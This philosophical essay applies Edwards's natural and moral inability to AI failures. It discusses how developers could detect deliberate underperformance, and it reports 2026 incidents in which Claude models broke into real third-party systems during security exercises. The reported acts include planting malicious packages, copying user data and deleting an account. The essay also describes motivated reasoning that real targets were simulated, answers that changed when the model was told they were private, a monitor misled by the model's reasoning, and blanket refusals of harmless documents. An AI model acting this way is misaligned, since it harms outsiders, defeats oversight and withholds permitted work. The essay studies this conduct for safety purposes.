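Suppose a model can act from motives. When it fails at a task, its developers will want to know whether it was incapable or unwilling. They can use Edwards's two kinds of inability to sort the possible explanations.

### An untranslated lease

A lawyer asks a model to translate a lease from Basque into English but does not get a translation. The model may have been trained on too little Basque to read the lease. Edwards would call this a natural inability, because the defect is in the understanding, and would excuse it completely.

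A model asked to translate a lease from Basque may read the language well but have no tool for opening the file. Or a separate filter might delete its translation because the lease mentions a gun cabinet. These obstacles excuse the model as fully as not knowing Basque would. In *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey*, Edwards compares a man born blind with a man who cannot see through a passing mist. The blind man is further from being able to see, but we would not blame either for failing to read a signpost.

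The model may instead have been working from false information. Suppose the company that runs the service wrongly told it that the lawyer had cancelled the job. Under Edwards's rule on ignorance, the model has a complete excuse if it had no means of learning the truth, but a much weaker one if the lawyer's own message included a request for the translation by Friday.

Finally, the model may have the skill, the file and the facts, and still send back a half-page summary because it prefers to avoid long, tedious work. This is a moral inability, which Edwards does not accept as an excuse. But unwillingness is not always a fault. If the lease were a forgery meant to cheat a tenant, a model that refused to translate it would resemble Edwards's child who cannot kill his father.

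A habit of refusal that comes from training is harder to classify. A model might refuse to work on any document that mentions a gun, even if the document is harmless. No outside program stops it, so the inability is moral by Edwards's definitions. Yet the model may still try to help the lawyer in every other way, like the woman who could not bring herself to bandage the cyclist.

### How to tell which explanation is right

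Obstacles are the easiest to detect because developers can check what the filter blocked and rerun the request without the filter. They can test for false information by correcting it and seeing whether the model then produces the translation.

When a model does a task poorly, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the skill or the inclination, because models can underperform on purpose. One approach is to keep the task the same and change the reasons for doing it. Suppose a model fails to translate a Basque document for a lawyer. If the lawyer then explains that a family will lose its home without the translation, and the model produces a good one, it could read Basque all along. If it still fails, we learn much less, because it may lack the skill or be too unwilling for that reason to persuade it.

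A little further training can help tell unwillingness from incapacity. If the model can translate the whole lease after training on fifty Basque sentences with English translations, it must already have had most of the skill, because nobody could learn a language from fifty sentences. If it improves only gradually over millions of sentences, the training is probably teaching it Basque.

A hidden skill does not prove unwillingness, however. The model may have misunderstood what the lawyer wanted until the examples made it clear. To conclude that it was unwilling, we would also need to find that its failures follow its preferences. For example, it might translate a Basque short story as long and difficult as the lease.

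Conversion could not separate a changed heart from a changed understanding, but developers can choose examples that teach a model very little.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside computer systems without permission. In these cases the models failed by not holding back. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

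- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company, copied users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and attacked neighbouring systems. It got into one, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
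- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks largely to a false belief and described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It was published on 30 July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this judgment in September. Anthropic now thought that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which it called biased reasoning, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

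Edwards would ask why the prospect of harming outsiders did not stop the models. He would excuse them if they lacked information or had a weak understanding, but not if they had a stronger wish to finish the exercise.

### Missing information

There is a good case that the models acted out of ignorance. An actor who fires a loaded gun is not a murderer if the stage manager told him it was a prop, and the people in charge had likewise told the models something false. None of the instructions listed which systems were off limits. Designers of security exercises also make their targets look realistic, so a realistic target is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

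Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with altered information. Evidence that the company was long-established made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Correcting the model's mistake changed what it did, so its ignorance seems to have been genuine.

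But Opus 4.7, like the man who threw away the letter about his debts unread, could have discovered its mistake. It raised the issue of permission in only 1.5% of replays, yet when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had. Their question may have prompted that answer, but the model needed no new facts to give it.

The evidence on whether Mythos 5 acted from ignorance is mixed. When Anthropic added a line stating that a system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When the model was about to commit to its plan, less explicit evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence.

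Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident, which occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this attack in a simulator in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. To the model's notes on its earlier work, they added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's owner was a real person uninvolved in the exercise.

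Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when its notes contained all 16 statements. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. An explicit order not to attack reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. These results are hard to explain by missing information, because the notes contained the facts and the model could draw the right conclusion from them.

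But it may not have drawn that conclusion while working. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 and the other models often attacked without reasoning about harm to real people. Edwards says a motive must be in view to move anyone, so a critic could say the harm was not in view until somebody asked.

### Weak understanding

To test whether the models had been unable to make sense of what they saw, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

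The gap shows that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, but the bias is smaller than the gap suggests. The fresh copies had not read the false assurance that there was no internet access, and unlike the original model, they were asked a direct question. Because developers train models largely in simulated settings, a model may also assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Similarly, an office worker who has sat through a hundred fire drills may ignore a real alarm without wishing anyone harm.

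Long sessions may also have impaired the models' judgment. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The model's willingness to admit real-world effects fell almost to zero late in the session, then rose to about 40% after software condensed the record of its work for the second time. If a shorter record helped, the long one may have confused the model much as tiredness confuses a person, and Edwards might excuse it to that extent.

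General weakness is a poor explanation, though. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 plainly invalid arguments for thinking that the project's owner was simulated. In one, the model took the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although the date was correct. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did. If a lack of intelligence were the cause, the weaker models should have used them more.

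### A motive that outweighed the evidence

All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. A habit of assuming that everything is a simulation would also produce errors in one direction, so the claim about a motive needs more support.

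Some of that support comes from changing the incentives. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's session with a new rule that let the model quit without penalty if it gave a good reason. It then quit every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. In other replays, the model had unmistakable evidence that its targets were real. It left those targets alone but always started looking for others that might be simulated. We would expect this if its drive to finish the exercise was affecting its judgment of what was real.

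The early Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit. By Edwards's definitions that was a natural inability, which excuses the model for not ending the session but not for the break-in, because it could have let the session run out.

Mythos 5 also changed its answers in suspicious ways. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less without any new information. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its answer was private.

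Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with additional exercises, including impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, this version scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Learning to accept failure should not make a model better at recognising a real website, so the lower score is further evidence that the model had been reasoning badly because it was unwilling to give up.

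Evidence from inside the model is weaker. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a method that turns the model's internal activity into words picked up a sign that they were real. Anthropic does not consider this decisive.

The best explanation for Mythos 5's behavior is that a motive outweighed the evidence, though the false assurance and the long session probably contributed. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Edwards could find fault here without finding malice, because wanting to finish a task is innocent, but a person who carries on after noticing that strangers may be hurt cares too little about them.

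Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not try, the main stated reason was a practical barrier, whereas Claude Opus 5 usually held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful. Edwards would credit only Opus 5 for holding back, because an obstacle seems to have been the main thing stopping Mythos 5, as the locked gate stops the proud rebel.

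### What would decide between the readings

Researchers could separate habit from motive by giving Mythos 5 the same evidence in an exercise that it can finish only if its surroundings are real. If it still called them simulated, it would be following a habit. If it accepted the evidence that they were real, its earlier conclusion probably depended on its motive.

To test whether the model failed because it lacked information or understanding, investigators could show a fresh copy the whole record of the session, including the false assurance but not the original model's reasoning, without giving it a task to complete. Anthropic has done something similar with a monitor, a different Claude model that looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. So a reader with nothing to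 gain could often recognize the problem from the actions and their results, but rarely did when it also read the model's excuses.

All such tests have to use simulations, so a model that says it is in one will be right. Newer Claude models attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real. A model that holds back only when it suspects a test would at least have shown that it is able to hold back.
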